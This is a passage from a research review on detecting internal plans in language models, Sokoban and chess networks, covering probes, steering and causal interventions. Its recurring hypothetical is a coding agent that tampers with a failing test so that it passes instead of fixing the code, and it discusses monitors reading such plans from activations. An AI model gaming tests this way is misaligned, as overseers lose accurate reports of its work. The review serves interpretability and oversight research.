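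The difference was much smaller on English text. A myopic model the size of GPT-2 had a prediction error of 3.40, compared with 3.28 for an ordinary model and 5.33 for one that could see only the current token. The myopic model therefore got most of the benefit of earlier text without pre-caching. However, pre-caching mattered more in larger models, in tests of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

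Newer results complicate this. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on children's stories and found a much larger difference, 3.29 for myopic models against 2.53 for non-myopic ones. They also deleted features one at a time from a finished model, Gemma 2 2B, to see whether each mattered more for the next token or for later ones. They then trained a linear predictor of tokens up to five places further ahead. If pre-caching explained why future tokens can be read from activations, this predictor should have relied most on the features that mattered more for later tokens, but it relied on them less than on the others.

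Rofin and colleagues call this "strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis" and conclude that look-ahead does not come from implicit planning. Their result is a good reason not to treat readable information as preparation, but a breadcrumb can also be a plan. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an," which depends on whether it will say "bookkeeper" or "accountant." A representation of "accountant" helps with the next token, so it needs no pre-caching, yet it would be a small plan if it caused the model to write "an." Pre-caching can also happen without a plan, since a stored sine represents no future action.

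### How specific is the information?

Patent law separates a general goal from a particular solution. Information decoded from a model's activations can likewise be as general as a goal or as specific as a particular solution. The table illustrates four levels of detail with the coding agent that changes a failing test.

| What a probe might read | Example in the coding agent | Closest decoding result |
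|---|---|---|
| A theme | It will do something about the failing test | Pochinkov and colleagues: a related subject or closer for 76% of paragraphs |
| A category | It will change the test and leave the function alone | Ma and Rui: the sound of a coming rhyme |
| A particular item | It will replace 29 with 28 | Pal and colleagues: the token after next, over 48% of the time |
| An ordered series | It will read the function, run the tests, then edit the number | None; Dong and colleagues predict only how many steps a solution has |

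A theme resembles a goal because it leaves open what the system will do. A category can be either a goal or a solution, depending on the problem. A probe that reliably detected "change the test" could support a claim about the agent's strategy, but not about the exact edit. A rhyme sound leaves open both the rhyming word and the rest of the line. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats planning for a family of rhymes separately from planning for a specific word.

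A specific prediction can still be trivial, such as predicting "York" after "New." Reading an ordered series of future actions from the activations would be more convincing, but the evidence that this is possible is poor. When Pochinkov and colleagues tried to decode an outline of a whole document from the activations at its start, they often recovered the general subject, but only 24% of the decoded outlines shared even minimal details with the real one.

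Their pasting method also resembles the legal test of completeness. The copy of the model stands in for the skilled person and has only the activations to work from. The copy produced a paragraph with at least moderately matching details 15% of the time, compared with 79% when the model could see all the earlier text. By this standard, the activations at the blank line usually held too little information to count as a complete idea of the paragraph.

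### What would make it permanent?

Conception also requires a "permanent" idea. Read literally, any activation meets this requirement, because a language model does not revise the activations of tokens it has already processed. The relevant test is whether the decoded content stays the same as the model writes, across repeated runs, and when the task is reworded.

Dong and colleagues applied their probes at successive points in a response and found that accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again toward the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overview, concentrates on local wording and then returns to the plan. But they trained these probes on activations from the end of the prompt, so the dip could mean that the model represents the same information differently later on. The model could also leave the information at the prompt and retrieve it when needed. The late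 rise may only reflect how much the text already reveals by that point. A better control would train a new probe at each point, compare it with a predictor that reads the text so far, and check whether the predictions within a single run stay the same.

Repeated sampling tests whether the outcome was already settled by the end of the prompt. All runs from one prompt have identical activations at that point, because randomness enters only when the program picks a token. If the coding agent edits the test in 25 of 50 runs, those activations can hardly have contained a firm decision to edit it, though some runs may have formed a plan later. Dong and colleagues used only the single most probable response to each prompt, so their labels don't show whether the model was almost certain to choose an animal or only slightly favored it. They suggest averaging over several samples or training the probe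 to predict the whole distribution. Maar and colleagues generated 50 couplets from each prompt, and a probing study could do the same to check whether its predictions match how often each outcome occurs.

A probe may also find an option that the model never takes. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin et al., 2025) compressed activations into a small set of codes and measured how much the codes from different parts of the computation had in common. It found that models keep information about correct continuations that they do not produce. The CRISPR scientists were in a similar position in October, when, in the Patent Trial and Appeal Board's view, they were still considering several designs. Reading "edit the test" from the activations is weak evidence of a settled plan if "repair the function" can be read just as easily.

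Researchers could test resistance to small changes by renaming the function, rewording the instruction or moving an irrelevant sentence. Neither the probe's prediction nor the agent's action should change. Researchers should also make changes that look minor but alter the task, such as correcting the function so that it already returns 29, and check that the prediction changes too. This second check is needed because a probe that always predicted an edit would also give the same prediction throughout the first test.

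### Predicting the future from the text alone

Researchers should also compare the probe with a predictor that sees only the visible text. A model computes its activations from that text, so they cannot contain information about the future that the text lacks, and a perfect predictor could always match the probe. The comparison is useful because real predictors are imperfect. If a simple classifier that counts words does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy does not show that the model worked anything out. If the probe does better, the model has probably computed something that is not obvious from the words.

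The main results on animals and paragraphs lack this control. Dong and colleagues compared their animal probe with random guessing. Pochinkov and colleagues compared theirs with copies of the model that had not seen the earlier text. But the original request typically listed the topics to cover, so a simple classifier that read it might also have guessed the next paragraph's subject fairly often.

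Studies of other questions show how much the baseline can matter. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe for whether an answer would be correct beat the best text-based predictor by at most about 3 percentage points. A probe for whether the model would refuse or make something up did so by 7.4 points. The paper's explanation is that refusing is the model's own decision, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. This is encouraging for the search for plans, but a refusal often shows in the first words of an answer and so requires little foresight.

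The text baseline should be strong. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes for the capabilities that a request calls for, using 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes were right 79% of the time, against about 62% for three text-based methods, including one that used another model's numerical summaries of the sentences. Researchers should also test other simple predictors. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe for whether a model was sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics problems clearly beat a word-based classifier, but its lead over a simple measure of the model's uncertainty was too small to distinguish from chance.

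For the coding agent, the baseline would use the instruction and any files the agent had opened by the time of the probe. Perhaps agents edit tests mostly when the instruction says "make the tests pass" and repair functions when it says "fix the bug." Counting words would then predict the edit as well as the probe does. The agent might still have planned the edit, since a plan can be predictable from the text, but the probe would add no evidence that it did.

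## What shows that an internal plan causes what a language model writes?

The best evidence comes from changing the supposed plan inside the network and observing the effect on the text. If a model plans to end a sentence with a particular word, removing its representation of that word should change both the ending and the words leading up to it. Researchers have produced both effects in several language models, but almost always when the planned text was a single word a short distance ahead.

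### Two definitions of planning

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, define planning by what happens when researchers suppress a feature. If yₙ is the token the model is about to write and yₘ is a later token, a feature active at an earlier position must meet two criteria to count as a plan for yₘ.

One criterion, "future-token encoding", requires the feature to represent the future token yₘ. To test this, researchers can pass the feature's direction through the network's final step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The token yₘ must be among the K highest-scoring tokens, where K is a cutoff the researchers choose.

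The other criterion is "precursor influence". Researchers subtract a multiple of the feature's direction from the activations at the earlier position and let the model write the text again. The subtraction must:

- change the next token, yₙ;
- change at least one token between yₙ and yₘ;
- remove yₘ from the text.

A model is planning for yₘ if a feature at one position meets both criteria. If the feature points to yₘ but has an effect only just before the model writes yₘ, Nainani and colleagues call this improvisation.

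Nainani and colleagues also have a "can't say" category for results that their criteria can't settle, and they left these out of their counts. Sometimes yₘ already appears in the prompt, so the feature might represent that earlier occurrence rather than a plan to write yₘ again. Other times the subtraction makes the model write nonsense. One attempt to suppress an opening bracket in a program made the model repeat the word "the". A model that has stopped writing code will also stop writing the planned token, whether or not it had a plan.

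Hanna and Ameisen define planning so that a model plans only if a single representation meets two conditions. Suppose the model has read n tokens and represents some token or concept t. In forward planning, the representation causes the model to write t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1, so t is not simply the next token. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write a context that "licenses" t, meaning words that t can suitably follow.

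Their example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin." A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning without backward planning, because the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was.

The definitions can disagree about the coding agent that changes a failing test. Suppose researchers suppress a feature for editing the test, and the agent then opens different files and never makes the edit. This result would meet Nainani and colleagues' definition, which requires the intermediate steps to change but does not require them to suit the outcome. Hanna and Ameisen's definition also requires evidence that the feature had made the agent choose steps that prepare for the edit, such as running the function to learn which wrong number it returns. This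 second definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of a plan. The requirement that the next token change is too strict for some plans, because an agent that plans to edit the test and one that plans to repair the function might both begin by opening the test file.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in the choice between "a" and "an". They used 458 descriptions of professions and everyday objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should lead to "an accountant". The answer needed "an" for 105 descriptions and "a" for the rest. They tested five sizes of Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open models.

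The researchers replaced part of each network with a substitute built from features, which let them trace how one feature affects another. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", before the model had written "a" or "an". Those features activated others that promote "an". To find features for the planned word automatically in every example, the researchers looked for features that were active at the last word of the prompt. Each feature also had to either promote the planned word or be one for which that word appeared in at least half of the ten texts that activated it most.

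When a model had correctly chosen "an", the researchers set the features for the planned word to zero, and the probability of "an" fell. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", they multiplied the same features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a". This makes sense because "a" is far more common in English, so a model can write it by default and needs the coming word only to override that default. A model that correctly writes "a therapist" may therefore not have planned anything.

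A large disturbance to a network can change its output even if the disturbed features have nothing to do with a plan. As a control, Hanna and Ameisen deleted or strengthened the same number of randomly chosen features that were active at the same word. Deleting them occasionally did some harm, but strengthening them did not help the model choose the right article.

Strengthening the "accountant" features might have promoted "an" only because the directions for the two words happen to be similar. To test this, the researchers strengthened the "accountant" features while holding all the model's other features fixed, which left only the direct effect on the output. Most of the benefit disappeared, and strengthening did harm about as often as it helped. The "accountant" features therefore work mostly through other features, such as those for saying "an". This is the study's most convincing result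 because it shows the model getting from the later word to the earlier one by an intermediate step.

Hanna and Ameisen use a second task to address the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. In this task, a model completes a sentence such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The verb depends on the number, and the interventions gave similar results for "is". It is hard to believe that the model stores "is 1 dog left" as a unit. Small models can work out that one dog remains, but they still write "there are 1 dog".

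Planning for "an" depended heavily on the size of the model:

| Parameters | Wrote "an" when the answer needed it | Features for the planned word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, and more often at 8 billion | Many more when the model was right than when it was wrong |
| 14 billion | More than 80% of the time | Many, whether the model was right or wrong |

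Even the largest model did not plan in every task of this kind. In Spanish, where a noun's gender determines whether "el" or "la" comes before it, no model chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen found few features for the coming noun, and changing them had little effect. They had more success with Chinese measure words, which resemble "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". When they exchanged the planned nouns between ten sentences, the measure word changed as expected in up to 52% of cases. They conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, for common patterns that matter most in training.

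Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They asked questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart", and changed the activations at the end of the question to push the model from one noun toward the other. In every model, this also shifted the choice between "a" and "an".

Their most useful control comes from a small experiment on Gemma-3-27B, one of Google's open models. They told the model that 4 of 7 keys were lost and asked it to say how many were left, starting with "Now there". When they steered it from the answer 3 toward the answer 1, it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. The change of verb alone doesn't explain the change of number, because the model never wrote "1" when they typed "is" into the prompt instead of steering. The steering must have affected the number in some other way. However, this prompt was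 unusually responsive, and across all the test questions with the answer 3, steering produced "1" only 9% of the time.

### Rhyming couplets

A couplet is a harder test because the planned word comes at the end of a whole line. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote that his hunger was "a powerful habit", changing the final word and dropping the "like a" comparison before it.

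They also found that the "rabbit" features activated features for making a comparison, which led the model to write "like." Changing the features at other tokens had no effect on the rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about moonlight, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green," where mentioning a meadow makes "green" fit the line. These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. However, Maar and colleagues point out that the results concern a few examples from a proprietary model, and outsiders can't reproduce them.

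Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, which wrote, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers searched for a plan at each token of the line and found none. One group of features represented sounds such as "et", another represented compulsion, as in "had to grab", and features for "habit" mattered only immediately before the word. The model apparently combined these features when it reached the end of the line. A reader could not tell from the couplets alone that one model had planned its rhyme and the other had improvised.

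#### Does the line prepare for the rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 on 985 first lines covering 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. In the larger models, they found a mechanism that needs little planning. These models begin the second line freely. As they near its end, they retrieve the sound they have to match from the end of the first line, then pick a word.

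Researchers tested for forward planning by suppressing the features for the first line's rhyme sound and strengthening those for a different sound. The two largest models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The earlier words of the second line also changed more than random variation in sampling would explain.

That did not yet show backward planning, because the new words might not have suited the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen therefore removed the last word from two versions of each model's second line, one written normally and one written under steering. They then had the model fill in the missing word while they continued steering toward the new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, that rhyme should have been more likely after it, but it was about equally likely after either line. Without steering, the model completed the steered line with the original rhyme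 almost 60% of the time. The largest models did slightly better on these measures, but this is weak evidence of backward planning at best.

The test could have missed some preparation. Steering continued while the model chose the last word, and its effect may have been strong enough to hide whether the rest of the line also helped lead to that word. When the steering was off, the original first line could still suggest the original rhyme.

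Maar and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the first line. They sorted rhymes into ten families, such as words ending in "-ight", and collected 105 first lines for each. They subtracted the average activations for one family from those for another, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. Most models then used the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. One model had followed a line about "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing." When steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light."

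Maar and colleagues then showed each model only its own second line, without the last word, and asked it to finish the line. Every model chose a word from the intended rhyme family more often than chance, even though the prompt didn't indicate that the line came from a couplet. The models completed lines written under steering with the new rhyme almost as often as they completed normal lines with the original one. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is "universal" in the models they tested, including those with only a billion parameters.

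The conclusion is too strong. In every model, the steering worked at the last word of the first line, where it could just change which sound the model tries to rhyme with. A model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the second line would also switch to the new rhyme. The evidence for planning therefore has to come from the words before the rhyme, but these could change even without a plan, because words in a rhyme family can share meanings as well as sounds, as "night", "light" and "bright" do. Steering with the average difference between two families might push the whole line toward the subject of light and darkness, which would make "light" a likely ending even if the model had not planned it.

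Maar and colleagues tried to steer two Gemma models between "night" and "light", which belong to the same rhyme family. The steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma-2-9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B, a smaller effect than steering had on the rhyme family. This suggests that these models' plans specify the rhyme sound more firmly than the exact word.

#### Where the rhyme is stored, and whether it moves

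If a model prepares a rhyme before starting the second line of a couplet, information about the rhyme may move from the last word of the first line to a later position. Ma and Rui looked for this in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They took two versions of a couplet that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one run into the other, one layer at a time, at either the last word or the line break. In one successful case, the first line ended with "a sudden sense of fright", but the model ended the second with "hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

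In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, copying the last word's activations worked in the early layers but largely stopped working around layer 30. Copying the line break's activations began to work at about the same depth and was most effective at layer 33, where it produced the new rhyme 63% of the time. Five attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, accounted for about 90% of that effect. The model had apparently passed the rhyme from the word to the line break.

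The other models relied on the last word throughout. As a control, Ma and Rui replaced activations at the last word with zeros or with activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather, and this almost never produced the new rhyme. They tested only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs.

The model could store a rhyme sound at the line break and use it only to choose the last word, so this experiment alone does not show backward planning. But Maar and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-27B at the line break, and its second lines suited the new rhyme about as well as when they steered it at the last word. Together, these results make Gemma-3-27B the best candidate for a planner among the open models. The evidence for most of the others is consistent with retrieving the rhyme from the earlier text when it is needed.

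### A plan in computer code

Nainani and colleagues also looked for plans in short Python programs. In their clearest example, Gemma-2-2B had to sort a list of school subjects and marks, such as ('English', 88), by the mark. It wrote this line:

`return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`

Python counts from zero, so the 1 selects the second item in each pair. After "sorted(marks", the model could write a comma and then specify how to sort, or it could write a closing bracket. A feature promoting "1" was already active at the word "sorted". When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket and ended the function. The resulting program would sort the list by subject, and it failed its tests. The digit 1 appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model was not just keeping track of a number it had seen.

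This meets Nainani and colleagues' definition, and the comma does prepare for the "1". It is less clear that the plan was specifically for the second item. The feature might represent any instruction about how to sort, and suppressing such a feature would also lead to a closing bracket. Researchers could check by replacing the feature for "1" with one for "0". If the plan specifies the item's position, the model should keep the comma and write "x[0]".

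The researchers analyzed 60 programming tasks that the model could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not classify the other 36. They found no rule that predicted which tasks the model would plan. They then gave the 24 classified tasks to the base version of the model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks.

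Some of the base model's failures involved plans for the wrong token. In one task, the model had features pointing to a correct formula and to an incorrect one. It wrote the incorrect formula, but suppressing the features for that formula led it to write the correct one. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction training helps a model choose between plans and does not create the ability to plan. The inference is plausible, but it rests on a few tasks that they selected because the instruction-trained model could solve them.

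### What interventions can get wrong

Steering can create a new plan instead of revealing an existing one. When Anthropic's researchers inserted "green" into a poem about moonlight, they showed that Claude could write toward a word it had been given, but not that it had chosen a word itself. Suppressing a feature that is already active, as in the "rabbit" experiment, is more convincing evidence of an existing plan because it adds nothing to the network.

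Ma and Rui acknowledge that the rhyme stored at Gemma-3-27B's line break might affect the text only when researchers put a different rhyme there. An experiment by Maar and colleagues on the same model gives some reason for this concern. When they prevented later tokens from using any information at the line break, the model still rhymed and prepared for its rhymes almost as well as before. It failed only when they also blocked the last word of the first line. The information at the line break can therefore control the rhyme, but the model doesn't need it to rhyme. The model may keep two copies of its plan, or it may be able to fall back on looking up the rhyme word.

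Interventions can also damage the text. Researchers often change features by several times their normal strength, which can put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. In the couplet experiment, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the new rhyme features by seven and the old ones by minus three. Such results are more credible when the text remains fluent and when an equally large but irrelevant change does not have the same effect. They are also more credible when the change produces the predicted word, such as "habit" in place of "rabbit", because general damage is unlikely to do that.

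A third danger is that the feature is mislabeled. Nainani and colleagues found features that met both of their criteria even though, of the ten tokens each feature promoted most, only one was a future token and the others seemed unrelated to the task. Suppressing such a feature could remove the future token by disrupting something other than a plan.

One of their main examples appears to have this problem. The model was given the instruction "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", and its formula included "(n + 2)". Nainani and colleagues traced a plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the instruction. But a model's activations at "find" can depend only on that word and the words before it, and the model had not yet read what it was supposed to find. The feature there was therefore not a plan to use this formula. Suppressing it still changed the program in all the required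 ways, so a feature can meet the criteria without being a plan.

As with the animal stories, an intervention that has no effect is only weak evidence that the model has no plan. The method may also have missed the relevant features. Hanna and Ameisen say that their rule for identifying rhyme features found only some of them. The search of Gemma-2-2B's "habit" couplet covered only features that the researchers' tools could detect, so its failure to find a plan does not prove that there was none.

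### Beyond single words

The largest plans in these experiments cover short phrases. In some Qwen-3 couplets, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features in the middle of simple children's stories, where the model probably was not already planning such a word. Strengthening the "dream" feature sometimes produced "had a recurring dream". But even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the target word and had preceding words adapted to it.

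In the other experiments, the model plans a noun, a number or a rhyme, and leads up to it with an article, a verb, a comma or part of a line of verse. Some of these plans, such as the one for "accountant", are definite enough to resemble the particular solution that the court required in the AZT case. But no plan in these experiments is a sequence of actions.

The coding agent's planned run would be such a series, with the edit perhaps thousands of tokens after the decision. To test whether a plan caused these actions, researchers could find a representation of "change the test" just after the agent reads its instructions and replace it with one of "repair the function". If the plan was the cause, the agent should then take different steps, such as looking for the leap-year rule in the code, and make a different edit. Hanna and Ameisen think their tracing method could be extended to general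 actions of this kind, but the models they studied were too weak for complex planning tasks.

Those models are small by the standards of 2026, and how a model is trained may matter as well as its size. During ordinary training, a model that fails to plan for "an" still receives the correct article from the training text before it predicts "accountant", so training penalizes the mistake only slightly. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own earlier choices, may put more pressure on it to plan. Developers train coding agents this way, so the weak planning in Qwen-3's couplets is a poor guide to what those agents can do.

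## What do game-playing networks show about plans made of several steps?

Game-playing networks show that a neural network can work out a route of many moves, change it before making the first move, and then follow it, even if nobody built a planning procedure into the network. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. A chess network also represents moves several turns ahead, but it doesn't carry a plan from one turn to the next, and it sometimes doesn't play the best line it has found.

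Plans are easier to study in games than in writing or coding. A Sokoban player has only four possible actions, so researchers can consider every option at every step. They can trace a decoded route across the board and check whether it takes a box to its target. They can also replay the same position as often as they like with one thing changed.

### A network without a planning procedure

A Sokoban level is a small grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player must push every box onto a target and cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the level impossible to finish.

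Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on this game by trial and error, with rewards for getting boxes onto targets. The network had no search procedure and no model of the rules for simulating future moves. Its three layers ran three times before each move, and it kept some of its activations from one move to the next. It solved 99% of ordinary test levels.

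Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior, including whether the network did better with extra time. They made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. The network then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. This suggests planning, but a complicated set of learned reflexes might also benefit from more computation.

### Reading the route

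In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the internal activations of a network of the same design. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. For many squares the correct answer was "never". When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

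Each probe received only the 32 activations for its own square in one layer, yet it did far better than probes given the board itself. This shows that the probes were not solving the puzzle themselves.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used similar probes on hard levels and predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance. A series of pushes is much more specific than a theme or a rhyme sound.

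It is less certain that the network represents the order of the series. A probe predicted fairly accurately which box the player would move next, but when the researchers used it to change the network's activations, the player's actions changed accordingly only 5.5% of the time. However, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that if two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the network stores the later push separately until the earlier one is over.

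### How the route changes before the first push

In some of Bush and colleagues' examples, the network first represents an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. In others, it changes which box will go to which target. To measure these revisions over 1,000 games, Bush and colleagues made the player wait five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. The decoded routes became better predictions of the player's later moves.

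Waiting helps because it prevents premature pushes. The network solved some levels only when it waited six steps first. Without the wait, it pushed the first box in these levels onto a target about four steps too early.

The network also delays without being forced to. Sometimes the player walks in a circle and returns to the same square without touching a box, which looks aimless from the moves alone and incurs a small penalty at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the decoded route was worse than usual when these circles began and improved about 60% faster during them than at other times. Forcing the player to stand still for the first six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. Training had apparently favored delay while the route was unfinished.

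Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) explained much of how the network builds a route. Some of its activations form grids that match the board, with one number per square. In a grid for "right", a high number means a box on that square will go right. The network first marks short segments beside the boxes and targets. It then extends them a few squares at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a segment and erase it, which lets another route take over. When two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. The researchers found the same main components in four more networks they trained from different random starting points.

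Researchers disagree about how far this counts as evaluating plans. Bush and colleagues think the revised routes suggest a search that evaluates its options. The 2024 study reported, with low confidence, no sign that the network compares the values of complete plans. The mechanism suggests a cruder process. The network usually chooses a short route because it connects the box to the target sooner, and the researchers could exploit this to make the network choose the longer of two routes. The network revises its plan by rejecting blocked routes and selecting among the rest, but it doesn't seem to calculate how long each route is.

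### Writing in a different route

To test whether the route causes the player's moves, Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. At every step, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added an arrow at the start of the long route, but left the network to compute the rest of it.

The player then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer the researchers changed. When the choice was about where to push a box, the figure was 56% to 81%. Random changes of a similar size produced the long route in at most about a third of levels. Disturbing the short route therefore explains part of the effect, but the content of the change clearly matters too.

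Results were weaker on ordinary hard levels, where Taufeeque and colleagues succeeded in changing the direction of single pushes 49.3% of the time on average. Many failures were pushes that would have trapped a box. At least one of the three other directions worked 82.5% of the time. Once they stopped interfering, the network usually found and followed a better route.

The most useful evidence of when the plan was formed comes from an experiment in the 2025 study. The researchers erased what the route grids had carried over from the previous step, while the network still had access to the current board. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other grids reduced it by 10.5%, and the number of grids erased did not fully explain the difference. If the network chose each move from scratch, losing the old route should have had little effect. This is good evidence that an earlier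 plan causes later moves.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents the trained Sokoban network and withheld Bush and colleagues' results. The agents recovered 75.8% of the findings on average. They did better with probes than with interventions, and they missed the finding that the network plans from both ends. The study is weaker evidence about the network than a clean independent replication would be, because Chung had also worked on the original paper. The agents had no web access, but the models behind them might have seen that paper in training.

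### Looking ahead in chess

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without that program. They selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not, because simple rules of thumb were less likely to solve these.

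In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the sacrifice because of the checkmate, it should already represent something important about h4. To test this, the researchers ran the network on a slightly changed version of each puzzle's board and copied the activations, one square at a time, into a run on the original board.

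Replacing the activations for the square where the player's second move would land, such as h4, greatly reduced the network's preference for the correct first move. The average effect would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Even the most influential unrelated square had less than a third of that effect, measured in log odds. The researchers also found a single number, out of about 1.5 million in the attention mechanism, that controls how much information passes from the later move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero would lower a 50% probability to 18% or less.

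A probe identified the player's second move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The trained network therefore represents a particular future move, and the interventions show that this representation affects the choice of the first move.

However, the network starts again from the board at every turn. Its representation of the rook move helps cause the knight sacrifice but is gone by the time the rook has to move, so the network has to find the checkmate again. The network shows backward planning here, but not the forward planning that the memory experiment demonstrated in Sokoban.

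Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves further ahead, up to the seventh in a sequence that counts both players' moves, though the probe was much less accurate at that distance. When two options were about equally good, disrupting the later move of one line often made the network favor the first move of the other, which suggests that it considers more than one line. The mechanisms also varied with the pattern of squares and with whether checkmate was near. Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching, which leaves open whether the network searches in general. But a stored pattern can still supply a plan if it represents a later move and that representation affects the earlier one.

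Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) raise a more serious problem in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first in the network's middle layers, but the network finally chose another. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, they could still read the later moves of the winning line, and those moves still raised the probability of the correct first move. Something else outweighed this effect, and the network often chose a quiet move instead of a sacrifice.

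The researchers suspected a learned preference for safe play. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. With the same change, it also solved about a third of another set of puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change partly improved its puzzle-solving in general. Even so, the result shows that a monitor could read a real and influential plan from a network and still predict the wrong action, in which case the plan wouldn't explain what the network did.

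### Does a plan have to be settled?

Patent law requires a definite and permanent idea, and in the CRISPR case the Patent Trial and Appeal Board treated later design changes as a sign that the inventors had not settled on one. By that standard, the Sokoban network's first route would often not count as a plan, because the network drops it within a few rounds of computation.

The network may have had a plan before the route stopped changing. Replacing a blocked route before any box has moved is good evidence of planning, because a system that chose each push only when it was due would have no later pushes to revise. An early route can also affect the player's moves before the network abandons it.

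Whether a plan stays fixed matters for a narrower claim, that the network had planned a particular push by a particular time. A reasonable date for the plan is the earliest point after which the decoded route to that push stays the same until the player makes it. Changes to other boxes' routes need not affect this date. The network's return to a better route after an intervention is a different kind of stability, which suggests a lasting goal of solving the level, since the route itself changed.

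### Why coding agents are harder to study

These results show that training by trial and error can produce multi-step plans, but not that coding agents have such plans. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a different type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but left open whether a general agent can learn to plan in a general environment. Jenner and colleagues caution that they can't immediately draw conclusions about language models from their result, and that chess may reward look-ahead unusually strongly.

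The Sokoban network has about 1.3 million parameters and does one task. Its activations follow the layout of the board, so researchers knew where to look for each part of the plan. There is no known way to match a coding agent's activations to files and commands like this, and the agent can make the same edit in many ways.

A game also defines what counts as success. A coding agent takes its goal from an instruction such as "make the test pass", which it could follow by fixing the code or by tampering with the test. A decoded plan that covers only the next few commands may therefore not reveal what the agent is trying to do. The agent can also write its plan down and read it later, whereas the Sokoban network has to keep its route in its activations.

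Most work on language models has tested for something smaller than a series of actions. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that studies of reasoning in simpler settings, including one on block-stacking by language models, often look for representations of states or single concepts rather than the plan itself. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) comes closer to testing agents. It gives language models written sub-goals in Sokoban, some of them impossible from the current position, and samples their responses. This can test how an agent handles a plan written by someone else, but not whether it formed one internally.

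Researchers could make coding more like a game by limiting an agent to a few commands in a small project that they can reset. They could then train probes on the agent's activations to predict whether it will later edit each file, change the activations to encode "never" for the test file, and see what the agent does.

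## Is a model's written reasoning a dated record of its plan?

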